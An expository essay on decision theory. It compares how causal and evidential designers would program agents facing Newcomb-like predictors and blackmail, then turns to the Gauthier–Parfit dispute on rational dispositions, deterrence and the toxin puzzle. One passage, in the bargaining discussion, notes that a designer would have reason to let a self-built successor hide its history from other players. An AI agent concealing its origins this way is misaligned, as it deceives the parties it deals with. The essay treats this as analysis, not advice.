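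The payoffs in the table depend only on what the agent does and what others expect it to do, so the table excludes cases like the predictor that pays agents for choosing alphabetically.

The designer may also be unsure when a predictor will have gathered its information. Suppose that the predictor is 99% accurate, and let *q* be the probability that its forecast depends on what she installs. Installing one-boxing then gains *q* × $980,000 on average and costs $1,000. She should install it unless *q* is below about one in a thousand, so in practice the successor would one-box against many predictors that had gathered their information too early for her choice to affect their forecasts.

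*Son of CDT*, a short Arbital entry, describes the moment of installation as having "magical significance" for the successor. Any agents the successor builds will keep the same date, because it judges their design from the standpoint of *T* as well. The successor is more stable than CDT in this respect, since it has no reason to replace itself as long as only behaviour affects the payoffs.

### Designing after the prediction

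A programmer who works after Newcomb's predictor has filled the boxes is in much the same position as the agent at *t* = 3. Suppose the predictor fills the boxes on Monday, she writes the program on Tuesday, and the program chooses on Wednesday. She can't affect what the boxes hold, and a two-boxer will collect $1,000 more than a one-boxer whatever they hold, so she writes a two-boxer.

Whether this is a mistake depends on how the predictor made its forecast. It may have read last year's version of the program without knowing that anyone would replace it. If that version was a one-boxer, the new two-boxer will probably leave with $1,001,000. An FDT designer would also write a two-boxer in this case, because the forecast does not depend on the procedure she is using to decide.

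But the predictor may have studied the designer on Monday and foreseen what she would write. In effect, the designer then faces Newcomb's problem herself, and she chooses one box or two by writing the program. Arbital concludes that in this case the successor takes both boxes. The designer's calculation is the same as before, since she can't affect Monday's forecast however it was made. The predictor foresaw that she would calculate this way and left the opaque box empty, so her program collects $1,000. If she had followed FDT, she would have written a program that takes one box, the predictor would have foreseen that, and her program would have collected the million.

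So handing the choice to a designer helps only if she acts before the predictor gathers its information. How early she must act depends on the predictor. As *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* notes, if the forecast rests on the agent's DNA at birth, CDT favours two-boxing from every standpoint after the birth. Under CDT, then, which policy looks best beforehand depends on the time from which the policies are evaluated.

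### Retro Blackmail

In Newcomb's problem, the successor's treatment of old predictions costs it a prize. That treatment can also leave the successor open to extortion, as Soares and Fallenstein show with a problem they call Retro Blackmail. The problem resembles the case of the extortionist with the virus, with the same $150 million in damage and $100 million ransom, except that the extortionist, an AI researcher, has a copy of the agent's *original* source code. The agent has a chance to modify itself so that it would refuse to pay, after the researcher gets the code but before the researcher decides whether to deploy the virus. The researcher knows about this chance and takes it into account.

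An agent that would take the chance to modify itself loses nothing. The researcher works out from its original code that it will do so and then refuse to pay, and therefore doesn't release the virus. An agent that would pass up the chance loses $100 million.

A causal agent declines the modification. It believes that the researcher's decision depends on what its original code would do, and that modifying itself now would not affect that decision. Let *r* be the probability that the researcher deploys the virus. If the agent modifies itself, it will refuse to pay and suffer the damage, so it expects to lose *r* × $150 million. If it stays as it is, it will pay the ransom, so it expects to lose *r* × $100 million. The agent therefore expects the modification to make no difference if *r* is zero and to increase its losses otherwise.

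It follows that the agent would pay to avoid the improvement. Soares and Fallenstein say that the price depends on the probability the agent assigns to the researcher's simulation of it also avoiding the improvement, and that this probability could consistently be 1. The agent is then sure that the virus is coming. If someone were about to turn it into an agent that refuses to pay, it would hand over $49 million to prevent this, because $49 million plus the $100 million ransom is still $1 million less than the damage. Its expectation is correct, because the researcher foresees that it will avoid the improvement and pay, and therefore deploys the virus.

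Letting the agent modify itself before the theft would not help, because the researcher would still steal the original code, which no later change can alter. The agent would therefore reason in the same way, and any procedure it installed would share the weakness. A causal *programmer* who expected the researcher to read the original code would have prevented the problem by writing an agent that refuses.

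Soares and Fallenstein ask why the builders of an intelligent system should work out the right decision theory first if the system can improve its own way of making decisions. They answer that a system that started with something like CDT would correct its behaviour towards future predictors but leave itself exposed to anyone who had its original code. The case requires an unusual extortionist, who can predict from the old code how the agent will rewrite itself. A weaker predictor would be less confident of payment and might leave the agent alone. But the agent can't fix the weakness by becoming more intelligent, since it fully understands the situation and still judges that the repair is not worthwhile.

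A similar problem can arise in bargaining. Arbital discusses the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes a division of $10 and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. If a causal proposer knows that the other player will refuse any offer below $9, it offers $9 and keeps $1. If the other player adopted this policy after studying the causal agent, but before that agent could rewrite itself, the causal agent will treat the policy as fixed and install a successor that also offers $9.

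Some people in online discussions doubt that this would work, because the other player has to know where the successor came from. If the successor could conceal its history, the other player might take it for an agent that had always followed FDT and would never give in. A causal designer would therefore have a reason to hide when she built it.

### Would CDT choose FDT after all?

A participant in one online discussion disputed that CDT would recommend a hybrid. The participant imagined a causal agent that wants to make as many paperclips as possible and can hand control either to the hybrid or to an agent that follows a logical decision theory without reference to a date. The second agent would do better in Newcomb's problem when the prediction came before the handover, so it would gain more resources and make more paperclips. The participant argued that the causal agent would choose the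 second agent because a causal agent does whatever causes the most paperclips.

Suppose the prediction was made the day before the handover. The causal agent can't affect that prediction, so it calculates that the hybrid will collect $1,000 more than the undated agent. If the predictor foresaw the handover, those who choose the undated agent usually find the box full. But their choice doesn't fill it, so under CDT the million doesn't count in favor of the choice. The paperclip argument wrongly relies on the choice causing the box to be full, when the two are only correlated.

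One defender of the argument later admitted assuming that the predictor would revise its forecast once the new agent took over. If it did, the forecast would depend on the handover, and the hybrid would one-box too. By CDT's standard, then, the hybrid earns as much as the undated agent when the forecast depends on the handover and $1,000 more when it doesn't.

There could be exceptions. Suppose that future trading partners will read the agent's code and deal only with agents that one-box even on old predictions. Installing FDT would then cause the agent to get better deals, so causal decision theory could recommend it. But the designer would have this reason only if others might read the code.

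The same disagreement came up in the comments under Carlsmith's *Can you control the past?* (2021), an essay that rejects CDT. One commenter wrote a dialogue in which two believers in CDT immediately commit to one-boxing, just in case. They then extend the commitment to every problem of that kind and arrive at something like FDT without doubting CDT. Another commenter, dxu, replied that the pair would one-box only if the predictor based its forecast on them as they were after the conversation. If it had made its forecast before they talked, they would take both boxes, even if it could foresee how the conversation would end.

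### A rule with a date in it

Arbital argues that the successor's dependence on a date counts against CDT. If CDT is correct, we have to study both how a rational agent chooses and the complicated procedure it would force on its future self. If logical decision theory is correct, a single principle covers both. Arbital compares the successor to a theory of belief that recommends ordinary standards of evidence for every subject except Fred from accounting, about whom we should believe whatever he tells us. We would be suspicious of a theory with such an exception. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly object that CDT recommends that agents abandon it for future Newcomblike problems but keep it for those already under way.

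Simplicity alone can't settle the matter, as Arbital acknowledges. The alphabetical rule is very simple, and it recommends itself, since "alphabetical" comes before "causal" and "logical". A causal decision theorist can also deny that the date is an arbitrary exception. People buy fire insurance before a fire, not after, and nobody objects that this practice depends on the date of the fire. The date matters because it separates what the buyer can still affect from what she can't. Likewise, 7am matters to the successor because that is when its designer acted.

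But a homeowner who decides to buy insurance after the fire has no twin whose decision matches hers. Carlsmith's main argument against CDT uses a case where the match is guaranteed. Two identical deterministic AI systems, far apart and with identical inputs, can each either send the other $1 million or take $1,000. Whatever one writes on its whiteboard also appears on the other's. A system that sends the million therefore receives a million, and one that takes the $1,000 gets only that. Carlsmith thinks the argument for sending the million is as good after the copying as before. If he is right, the successor is wrong to defect against a copy made too early, because the date of copying doesn't affect what is rational.

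A commenter on the essay raised a good objection to this. Carlsmith rules out the outcome in which one system sends the money and the other doesn't, because the systems are identical and deterministic. But if the program will take the $1,000, the outcome in which both send the money is also impossible. A deliberating agent has to consider some things that won't happen, and the theories differ on which of these to take seriously. A causal decision theorist imagines her own act changing while the copy stays the same, and on that way of imagining things, the date is right.

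The date is therefore weak evidence against CDT for anyone who hasn't already taken a side. It does show that the successor is a poor account of what the agent can affect. At the boxes, the agent has no more causal influence over an 8am scan than over a 6am scan, yet it gives up $1,000 if the scan was at 8am and not if it was at 6am. This makes sense as an instruction from a designer who chose it between those two times. A causal decision theorist doesn't have to defend it as a standard of rational action, and can say that taking both boxes is rational in either case.

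The designer then has to accept that CDT gives conflicting advice at different times to an agent that has learned nothing surprising. In Arbital's illustration, a causal agent that expects to meet the predictor might pay $100, or even $100,000, for an assistant who will threaten to shoot it unless it leaves the $1,000 behind. Once the predictor has gone, the same agent would pay another $100 to make the assistant go away, even if it believed that the predictor had foreseen this and left the opaque box empty.

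Installing the successor ends the disagreement, and a causal agent has reason to do it as early as possible. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter on Carlsmith's essay, suggests thinking of a CDT agent as one that stops caring about events as they pass beyond its influence. Self-modification prevents further losses of this kind but does not recover earlier ones. If the agent delays, others may make more predictions from its unmodified form, or more copies of it, and the successor will ignore them all.

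## What a designer who follows evidential decision theory would build

A programmer who follows causal decision theory (CDT) and starts work on Tuesday, after Newcomb's predictor has filled the boxes, writes an agent that takes both boxes. In the same position, a programmer who follows evidential decision theory writes an agent that takes only the opaque box, provided that what she writes is evidence of what the predictor forecast. If the predictor studied her on Monday and is usually right about such programmers, writing such an agent is evidence that the opaque box is full. It would have been equally good evidence before the prediction, so the timing doesn't affect her choice, although it does affect the CDT programmer's.

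What an evidential designer builds does depend on how much she knows. Take the predictor that bases its forecast on a programmer's age and education. If she knows only that it is usually right, writing a one-boxer is still evidence that the box is full, so she writes one. But she knows her own age and education, so if she also knows how the predictor uses them, she can work out its forecast herself. Her choice of program then gives her no further evidence about the box, and she writes a two-boxer.

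In the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that follows EDT takes one box, which is what a designer who follows EDT wants. The designer and the agent disagree when the agent will learn something that the designer does not yet know.

### Transparent boxes

Allan Gibbard and William Harper described a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. If an evidential agent sees the million, it can get $1,000,000 by taking one box or $1,001,000 by taking both. If it sees an empty box instead, it can get nothing or $1,000. Either way, it is certain of the contents, so its choice gives it no evidence about them, and it takes both boxes.

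The designer, who has not seen the boxes, considers which program the predictor will reward. Meacham has to bar some programs, such as one that takes both boxes when it sees the million and one box when it doesn't, because every forecast about it would be false. If a program takes one box only when it sees the million, either forecast would come true, and Meacham assumes that a stingy predictor would then leave the box empty. To have a good chance of the million, the designer must write a program that leaves the $1,000 behind *even if it can see that the other box is empty*. With a 99% accurate predictor, this program averages $990,000, while an evidential agent averages $11,000. The designer accepts that about one time in a hundred her program will leave a visible $1,000 and get nothing.

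Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, explains formally why looking changes the evidential verdict. Let $I_k$ be the different things the agent might learn. Its present credence in an outcome *O*, given act *A*, is

$$Cr(O \mid A) = \sum_{k} Cr(I_k \mid A)\, Cr(O \mid A \,\&\, I_k)$$

but the credence it expects to have after learning is

$$E[Cr'(O \mid A)] = \sum_{k} Cr(I_k)\, Cr(O \mid A \,\&\, I_k)$$

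Under evidential decision theory, an act's value now differs from the value the agent expects it to have after she learns more whenever the act is evidence about what she will learn. Arntzenius gives a version of Newcomb's problem with prizes of $10 and $1 and a predictor that is right 90% of the time. Before Mary looks in the opaque box, she values taking only that box at $9 and taking both boxes at $2. She knows that after she looks, she will value taking both at $1 more than taking one, whatever she sees.

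He thinks this is a defect in EDT. Suppose a friend who started with the same beliefs and values as you learns more than you know, and can only advise you. Surely you should take the advice, and your better-informed future self is like this friend. Causal agents in Newcomb's problem do take it, because they use their unconditional credences about what is in the box, and the average of their possible future credences equals their current ones. An evidential agent could reply that the friend will recommend both boxes whatever he has seen, so she learns nothing about the money from his advice. This is a fair reply, but in making it she concedes that she expects to disagree with someone who knows more than she does and wants the same things.

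*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) describes a case called Optional Newcomb, in which the experimenters will reveal the contents of the opaque box unless the agent pays them $1. An evidential agent expects to take both boxes if it learns the contents and one box if it doesn't, so it pays. With a 99% accurate predictor, it would pay up to $979,000. It would rather pay nothing and commit its later self to one-boxing even after seeing the contents, which is what its designer would have built it to do.

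### A designer who has looked

If the designer looks into the boxes before she writes the program, she will write a two-boxer. If she sees the million, a one-boxer will collect $1,000,000 and a two-boxer $1,001,000. If she sees an empty box, a one-boxer will collect nothing and a two-boxer $1,000. When she couldn't look, she preferred to write a one-boxer because doing so was evidence that the box held the million. Once she has seen what is in the box, her choice of program gives her no further evidence about it.

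This table compares the designers of a program that will see both boxes, assuming the predictor can foresee what they will write.

| When the designer writes the program | Causal designer | Evidential designer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction | one-boxer | one-boxer |
| After the prediction, before seeing the boxes | two-boxer | one-boxer |
| After seeing the boxes | two-boxer | two-boxer |

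An evidential designer's recommendation depends on what she already knows, so it changes when she learns something that bears on the prediction. She should therefore finish her program before she gathers that information. A causal designer's recommendation depends on what her choice can still cause, and it changes when the predictor makes its forecast, so she should finish before the predictor gathers its information. Soares and Fallenstein say that EDT is unstable under self-modification in much the same way as CDT. An evidential agent that can rewrite itself should do so before it learns anything that bears on the prediction.

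Meacham considers an agent that has always known the contents of the boxes, because its initial credences include them. It would commit itself to taking both, and it would usually end up poor. He does not count this against EDT. In the transparent-box case, he objects to an agent expecting one-boxers to do better and then taking both boxes anyway. An agent that has always known the contents never expects this, because it always thinks, correctly, that taking both will get it $1,000 more.

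A critic could point out that if the predictor has a 99.9% chance of being right, committed one-boxers have better prospects by the objective chances. Meacham replies that if the agent doesn't know the chances, the critic is exploiting its ignorance. If it does know them, its certainty about the boxes conflicts with its beliefs about the chances, so it is no surprise that the agent does badly.

Other theories may share this instability. Philosophers have charged these two with dynamic inconsistency, meaning roughly that their followers make plans and later choose against them. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) argues that, given the assumptions about knowledge behind these charges, every theory that satisfies a certain pair of attractive postulates faces a similar problem.

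### Bets on the Yankees and the Red Sox

In the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, evidential and causal agents both fail to get the million. Arntzenius also found a case in which following EDT costs money and following CDT does not.

The Yankees and the Red Sox will play a series of baseball games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each one. The agent must bet on every game. A bet on the Yankees pays $1 if they win and loses $2 if they don't. A bet on the Red Sox pays $2 if they win and loses $1 if they don't. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win its next bet.

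Suppose the agent hears "you will win". If it bets on the Yankees it will win $1, and if it bets on the Red Sox it will win $2, so an evidential agent bets on the Red Sox. Now suppose it hears "you will lose". It will lose $2 on the Yankees or $1 on the Red Sox, so it bets on the Red Sox again. Over ten games, Meacham calculates, it can expect to win once and lose nine times:

$$1 \times \$2 - 9 \times \$1 = -\$7$$

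An agent that always bets on the Yankees can expect to win nine times and lose once:

$$9 \times \$1 - 1 \times \$2 = +\$7$$

The announcements mislead the evidential agent because they are about its bet, not the teams. "You will win" means that whichever team the agent bets on will win. The agent therefore compares a $1 win with a $2 win, without taking into account how rarely the Red Sox win.

The designer has heard no announcement, so she still takes into account that the Red Sox rarely win. The predictor will usually announce "you will win" to a program that always backs the Yankees, and "you will lose" to one that always backs the Red Sox. She considers only these two programs, because if a program changed its bet according to the announcement, the predictor would sometimes have no true announcement to make. She therefore writes the program that always backs the Yankees.

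A causal agent makes these bets without help from a designer, because the announcement doesn't affect the game. But Arntzenius has to assume that the agent has no beliefs about which bet it will place. If it were sure it would back the Yankees, it would infer from "you will lose" that the Red Sox were about to win, and it would want to switch.

Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, object that the example is subtly incoherent and that it averages the returns over the wrong set of acts. The point about averages gives an evidential agent a reasonable defence of its choice. Among bets placed after the words "you will win", those on the Red Sox pay twice as much, and among bets placed after "you will lose", they lose half as much. But this defence doesn't apply to the designer, because she is choosing for all ten games and so should compare the ten-game totals.

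A newer case does without announcements about the agent's own bet. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a game in which the agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and then says "Up" or "Down". A demon, which has very reliably predicted what the agent would say after each result, hears the word and tries to guess how the coin landed. The agent's payoffs are:

| Coin and word | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
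|---|---|---|
| Heads, "Up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, "Down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, "Up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, "Down" | 0 | 44 |

After heads, any sensible agent says "Up". Suppose the coin lands tails. If an evidential agent says "Down", the demon has almost certainly foreseen this and will guess tails, so the agent gets 44. If it says "Up", the demon has almost certainly foreseen that it would say "Up" after either result. The demon then learns nothing from the word and guesses at random, so the agent's expected payoff is (40 + 28)/2 = 34. The evidential agent therefore says "Down" after tails. But then the demon can infer heads from "Up", so the agent gets only 40 after heads. It averages 42, while an agent that always says "Up" averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28)/4 = 127.

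An evidential designer who writes the program before the toss wants it always to say "Up". Some versions of CDT also recommend that the agent say "Up", though causal decision theorists disagree about such cases. Weatherson notes that the comparison depends on the prize of 400. If the prize were less than 60, the evidential agent would have the higher average, but nothing about its decision after tails would change. The designer cares about the prize because the coin might land heads, while the agent has seen tails and knows that it can't win the prize.

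### Evidential Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein describe a case in which the agent learns something by receiving a message. A program that trades shares assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal, and can predict the program perfectly from its source code. The researcher sends it a message demanding $100 million if exactly one of these is true:

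- there is no scandal, and the program will pay
- there is a scandal, and the program will refuse

The message explains this arrangement without revealing which condition holds. An evidential agent that receives it pays, because it reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, while if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million.

The designer looks at what happens to each kind of program, whether or not the message arrives.

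| | Scandal (0.4%) | No scandal (99.6%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that pays | no message, loses $150 million | message, pays $100 million | $100.2 million |
| Program that refuses | message, loses $150 million | no message, loses nothing | $0.6 million |

She builds the program that refuses, because scandals are equally common for both programs and the $99.6 million difference buys no protection. Levinstein and Soares (2020) make this point in *Cheating Death in Damascus* with a homeowner who gets a similar letter about termites. Her willingness to pay blackmailers doesn't affect how often houses are infested. In the case of the extortionist with the virus, however, being a program that refuses does prevent the attack.

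A causal agent refuses to pay the researcher, and a causal designer would build it to refuse no matter when she wrote its program. The evidential designer's choice depends again on her information. If she writes the program after the message has arrived, and the researcher has foreseen what she will write, she writes one that pays, for the same reason that an evidential agent would pay. But if she learns directly whether there is a scandal, before any message arrives, she has no reason to want a program that pays. If there is no scandal, a program that pays will lose $100 million and one that refuses will lose nothing. If there is a scandal, either program will lose $150 million.

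Isaacs and Levinstein offer a case that doesn't require anything as far-fetched as a perfect predictor of programs. Kidnappers toss a fair coin and will torture their prisoner, John, if it lands tails. He first goes through two rounds, in each of which a light flashes red or green. The light has a 90% chance of being red if the coin landed tails, and a 90% chance of being green if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that any later light is red too. The kidnappers then erase his memory of the round. He is sure that he makes the same decision every time he sees red.

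If John is someone who refuses to pay, a red light makes him 90% confident that he will be tortured. If he is someone who pays, the two lights must be either red and red, which means a 90% chance of torture, or green and red, which means a 50% chance, so his confidence is somewhere between the two. Paying is therefore better news, and EDT recommends it. Someone choosing John's policy before the coin toss would tell him to keep his money, because the chance of torture is 50% under either policy and paying costs $1.09 on average.

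The calculation relies on a disputed view about evidence. John doesn't know which round he is in, and some philosophers think that when he sees red *now*, he learns only that he sees red at least once. On their view, paying does not lower his credence that he will be tortured, so EDT gives him no reason to pay.

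## Does a good disposition make the resulting act rational?

A designer who follows evidential decision theory and has not seen the transparent boxes writes a program that will leave a visible $1,000 behind. Her theory recommends writing this program, but it would also recommend taking the money if she stood in front of the boxes herself. The program's choice is rational if the transfer principle is true. According to this principle, if it is rational to give an agent a disposition, it is rational for the agent to act on it. Those who accept the principle can argue from what designers should build to what agents should do, while those who reject it can say that a rational designer sometimes builds an agent that acts irrationally.

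David Gauthier defended versions of the principle from the 1970s to the 1990s, and Derek Parfit argued against them. They wrote about people who shape their own characters, so the designer and the agent are the same person at different times. For the purposes of the dispute, both assumed that being rational means doing as well as one can for oneself.

### A farmer who is about to retire

Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) adapts a story from David Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready to harvest next week, and his neighbour's a week after that. Each would do better if they harvested both fields together than if they worked alone. Suppose help is worth 3 units to the farmer who receives it and costs 1 unit to the farmer who gives it. The first farmer is moving to Florida after the harvest, so his reputation doesn't matter to him, and he has no particular feeling for his neighbour. Once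 she has helped him in return for his promise to help her, he will end up with 3 if he breaks the promise and 2 if he keeps it.

If he judges each act by its consequences, he will break his promise. His neighbour knows this and is a good judge of sincerity, so she stays at home and both get 0.

Gauthier concludes that the farmer has misunderstood his reasons. The farmer would like to give a sincere assurance and then break it, but he can't plan to do that, because an assurance he plans to break isn't sincere. His best available plan is to give the assurance and honour it, for a payoff of 2. Gauthier thinks this makes it rational to help when the time comes, even though helping then lowers the farmer's payoff by 1 and brings him nothing in return.

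In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier had argued that an act is rational if it expresses a rational disposition, and that a disposition is rational if the agent can expect at least as much utility from having it as from having any alternative. He called this "utility-maximization at the level of dispositions to choose". An agent would do even better by seeming trustworthy without being so, but Gauthier thought people are too "translucent" for this, meaning that others can often see what they intend.

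One could instead say that it is irrational for the farmer to help, but rational for him to convince himself otherwise so that he can give a sincere assurance. Gauthier thinks this description is attractive because people assume that action is like belief. A false belief can be worth having, because whether a belief is true doesn't depend on whether holding it is useful. If acts were also judged by a separate standard, such as how well the agent's life will go from then on, an irrational act could be worth committing oneself to. Gauthier denies that acts have such a standard. He holds that an act is rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it, and that a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes one's life go best, counting the benefits of the assurances it lets one give. He admits that the rival description is consistent, but under it rational deliberation defeats its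 own purpose, and he sees no reason to accept that when another account avoids it.

### The coconut and the drug

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit concedes that Gauthier's view may seem plausible when we apply it to keeping promises, so he tests it on threats.

Two people live on a desert island, and each can see the other's dispositions. One makes himself a threat-fulfiller, who regularly threatens to explode a bomb unless the other obeys him. The other avoids becoming his slave in the only way he can, by making himself a threat-ignorer, since there is no point in threatening someone who visibly ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the threat-fulfiller announces that he will blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The threat-ignorer knows that if he refuses, they will both die.

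Parfit grants that it was rational to become a threat-ignorer but denies that it is rational to refuse to hand over the coconut. Gauthier at first accepted that refusing was rational, and in 1986 he replied, "We are unmoved."

In Parfit's other case, a robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man unlocks his safe. Giving in is dangerous too, because the robber may kill the whole family to reduce his chance of being caught. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane. The robber can see that threats no longer work and that the man is in no state to call the police, so he has less reason to kill anyone. While the drug lasts, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them.

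Parfit grants that it was rational to take the drug, and that for a while insanity is the best condition for the man to be in, but he denies that the beating and burning are rational. Gauthier answered that these acts help to convince the robber, which would make them rational on anyone's view. Parfit then changes the story so that the robber watches the man take the drug and already knows what it does. The crazy acts now achieve nothing, but they still come from the best disposition the man could have, and Gauthier had written of this disposition that "the actions to which it gives rise are rational actions". Parfit points out that even Hume required a rational agent to be trying to achieve his aims, and this man is trying to frustrate his own.

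A defender of Gauthier might say that the drugged man isn't deliberating, so his behaviour is neither rational nor irrational. This would help if the drug merely made him thrash about. But Parfit allows that the man may burn the manuscripts *because* he believes doing so is irrational, and that is a way of choosing, although a very strange one.

The defender might also say that the man can't help what he does. Parfit replies that this may excuse him but doesn't make his acts rational. If nothing stops someone from acting differently except his own desires and dispositions, he could have acted differently in the sense that matters here. Otherwise, if determinism is true, every act would be rational. Likewise, a program can only do what its code makes it do, and if that made its choices rational, no program could choose irrationally.

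### Gauthier's restriction

Gauthier later narrowed his principle. In *Assure and Threaten*, he argues that an agent should honour an assurance only if, when the time comes, she still expects honouring it to leave her better off than if she had never given it. The farmer should help, because helping yields 2, whereas never having given the assurance would have yielded 0. Someone who promised to meet a friend "come what may", forgetting that he needed the time to prepare for an important interview, may break his promise.

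The comparison is with giving no assurance, not with giving the best one available. Gauthier explains why with the example of a buyer who offers $100 for something the owner would have sold for $50. If the buyer could refuse to pay whenever he decided he had offered too much, nobody who knew this would sell to him.

We can apply the same restriction to Parfit's cases. If the threat-ignorer refuses to hand over the coconut, he will die. If he had never become a threat-ignorer, he would be alive, though a slave. Assuming he prefers slavery to death, the restriction implies that he should hand over the coconut, which seems right. But Parfit then supposes that without the disposition the man would have died some time ago, perhaps by obeying a fatal order, and that a rescue party has just landed, so he will soon be free if he gives up the coconut. In this version, the disposition has left him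 better off overall even if it kills him today, so the restriction implies that he should refuse and die. This is hard to accept, because he keeps the years the disposition gave him whatever he does now.

The drugged man's acts can pass the test as well. He is better off with burnt manuscripts and bruised children than he would have been without the drug, when the robber might have killed them all. Gauthier's 1994 account can avoid this result, because it commits an agent only to acts he had to intend in order to do something earlier. The farmer had to intend to help in order to give a sincere assurance, but a man can swallow a drug without intending to burn anything. This restriction doesn't help with the coconut case, since becoming a threat-ignorer involves intending to ignore threats.

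Parfit considers a stricter rule, that acting on a disposition is rational only if *having it now* is making one's life go better. Under this rule, the threat-ignorer should hand over the coconut. But the farmer should break his word, because being trustworthy stops benefiting him once his neighbour has helped. Gauthier developed his theory to show that keeping such agreements is rational, so he can't adopt this rule without losing his main result.

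| When is it rational to act on a disposition? | Farmer helps in return | Threat-ignorer, once saved by his disposition, refuses the coconut | Drugged man burns his manuscripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whenever it was rational to acquire it | rational | rational | rational |
| If acquiring it has left the agent better off overall | rational | rational | rational |
| If having it now benefits the agent | irrational | irrational | rational |
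| Only if the act itself is best for the agent | irrational | irrational | irrational |

None of these rules gives the verdicts that most people would want, which are probably that the farmer's act is rational and the other two are not.

The restriction also separates the best disposition from the rational act. Gauthier describes two farmers who share the upkeep of a lane. One plans to stop contributing, and the other threatens to let the lane fall into ruin if that happens. If the threat fails and he carries it out, he will have no lane, which he likes less than maintaining it alone, as he would have done had he made no threat. Under the restriction, he therefore shouldn't carry out the threat. Since he knows this in advance, he can't make the threat sincerely, even if a sincere threat would almost certainly have worked.

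Some agreements have the same structure. MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, imagines a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the other player moves first. He will make it 80% likely that he cooperates, provided the agent makes it certain that she will cooperate afterwards. With the payoffs used earlier for the game between copies, this deal is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 to her on average, while mutual defection is worth 1. A designer would want an agent that accepts the deal and keeps to it. But if the other player happens to defect, cooperating leaves her with 0, less than she would have had without the deal. The restriction then makes it irrational for her to cooperate, so she can't commit to it beforehand. The restriction makes Gauthier's verdicts about acts more plausible, but they no longer follow from which agent it would be best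 to build.

### Before and after the attack

Critics used the case of nuclear deterrence to identify a problem about timing in Gauthier's original principle. The leader of a nuclear power expects an attack unless she really intends to retaliate. She can't bluff, and she wants only to minimize harm to everyone. Forming the intention is her best option, because it will probably prevent the attack. If the attack comes anyway, retaliating will only kill more people. Gauthier argued in 1984 that since it is rational for her to form the intention, it is rational to carry it out.

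MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, reports an objection by Mark Vorobej, who accepts for the sake of argument Gauthier's view that an act is rational if it expresses the best disposition. Before the attack, the leader's best disposition is to retaliate. After the attack there is nothing left to deter, so the best disposition is not to retaliate, and by Gauthier's standard the leader should not. Gauthier also holds that nobody can rationally intend an irrational act, so the leader could not rationally have intended, before the attack, to retaliate.

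The successor of CDT includes a date for much the same reason. A disposition worth installing on Monday may not be on Tuesday, and the transfer principle doesn't specify which day determines whether the resulting act is rational.

MacIntosh argues that two readings of "intention" fail to rescue Gauthier. On the first, an intention is a promise to oneself. But the leader cares only about reducing harm, so having made a promise gives her no reason to keep it. On the second, forming an intention means closing the question and acting later without further thought. But once the attack has happened, she has every reason to think again, since doing so would prevent pointless deaths.

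He then tries treating the disposition as a mechanism that she can't switch off, like a doomsday machine in her head. People can have a perfectly good reason to install a doomsday machine, because it will probably prevent an attack, even though they don't want it to go off. But if the mechanism launches the missiles, the leader doesn't choose to retaliate at that moment, any more than she would if the machine were in a bunker. MacIntosh compares her to a man who puts slow poison in someone's soup and repents after the victim has eaten it. The man killed freely, but he didn't choose to kill at any time after the meal. We could count the launch as a late part of her original act of installing the mechanism. Even then, she wouldn't be making a rational choice after the attack, and Gauthier wanted to establish that she would be.

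Gauthier could insist that only the date before the attack counts, because otherwise the threat would not deter anyone. MacIntosh thinks this is wishful thinking. It would be useful to the leader if retaliation were rational, but that doesn't make it so. In his 2013 paper he argues that the restricted theory has the same fault. Once the neighbour has helped with the harvest, the farmer would do better with a new intention to stay at home, so even the restricted theory seems to recommend that he adopt it. Gauthier answered in correspondence that someone who would switch like this never had the most advantageous style of deliberation, because others would know that his commitments were empty. MacIntosh agrees, but doubts that anyone whose desires stay the same can deliberate in a way that avoids the problem.

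MacIntosh's solution is for the leader's desires to change. She should come to want harm kept to a minimum unless someone attacks, in which case she should want retaliation above everything else. Retaliating will then be the best act by the desires she has when she does it, and she will have no reason to change them back. MacIntosh argues that if she is fully rational, her desires will change without help from, say, a hypnotist, just as her beliefs change when she gets new evidence.

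Even if people could do this, it would not show that the transfer principle is true, because the person who retaliates no longer has the aims they had when they made the threat. Gauthier's claim was about an agent whose aims stay the same, and MacIntosh concludes that retaliating is still irrational for such an agent.

### The toxin puzzle

Examples involving bombs and burning manuscripts may distort our judgment because the outcomes are so terrible. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) offers a case in which little is at stake when the agent acts. A billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, a reliable brain scanner detects that you *intend* to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink the toxin to be paid. If you form the intention, the money will be in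 your account hours before the time for drinking it.

Intending to drink is harder than it looks. If you plan to change your mind tomorrow, you don't now intend to drink. The contract forbids giving yourself an extra reason to drink, such as hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't. It also forbids hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the facts. Kavka also removes the suggestion that drinking goes along with winning, as one-boxing does in Newcomb's problem. You are the first person to get the offer or, in another version, past winners drank less often than past losers. When the afternoon comes, you can check your account, so drinking will neither bring you the money nor be evidence that you have it.

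Kavka concludes that our reasons for acting constrain what we can intend, just as evidence constrains what we can believe. In his toxin puzzle, the million-dollar prize gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it.

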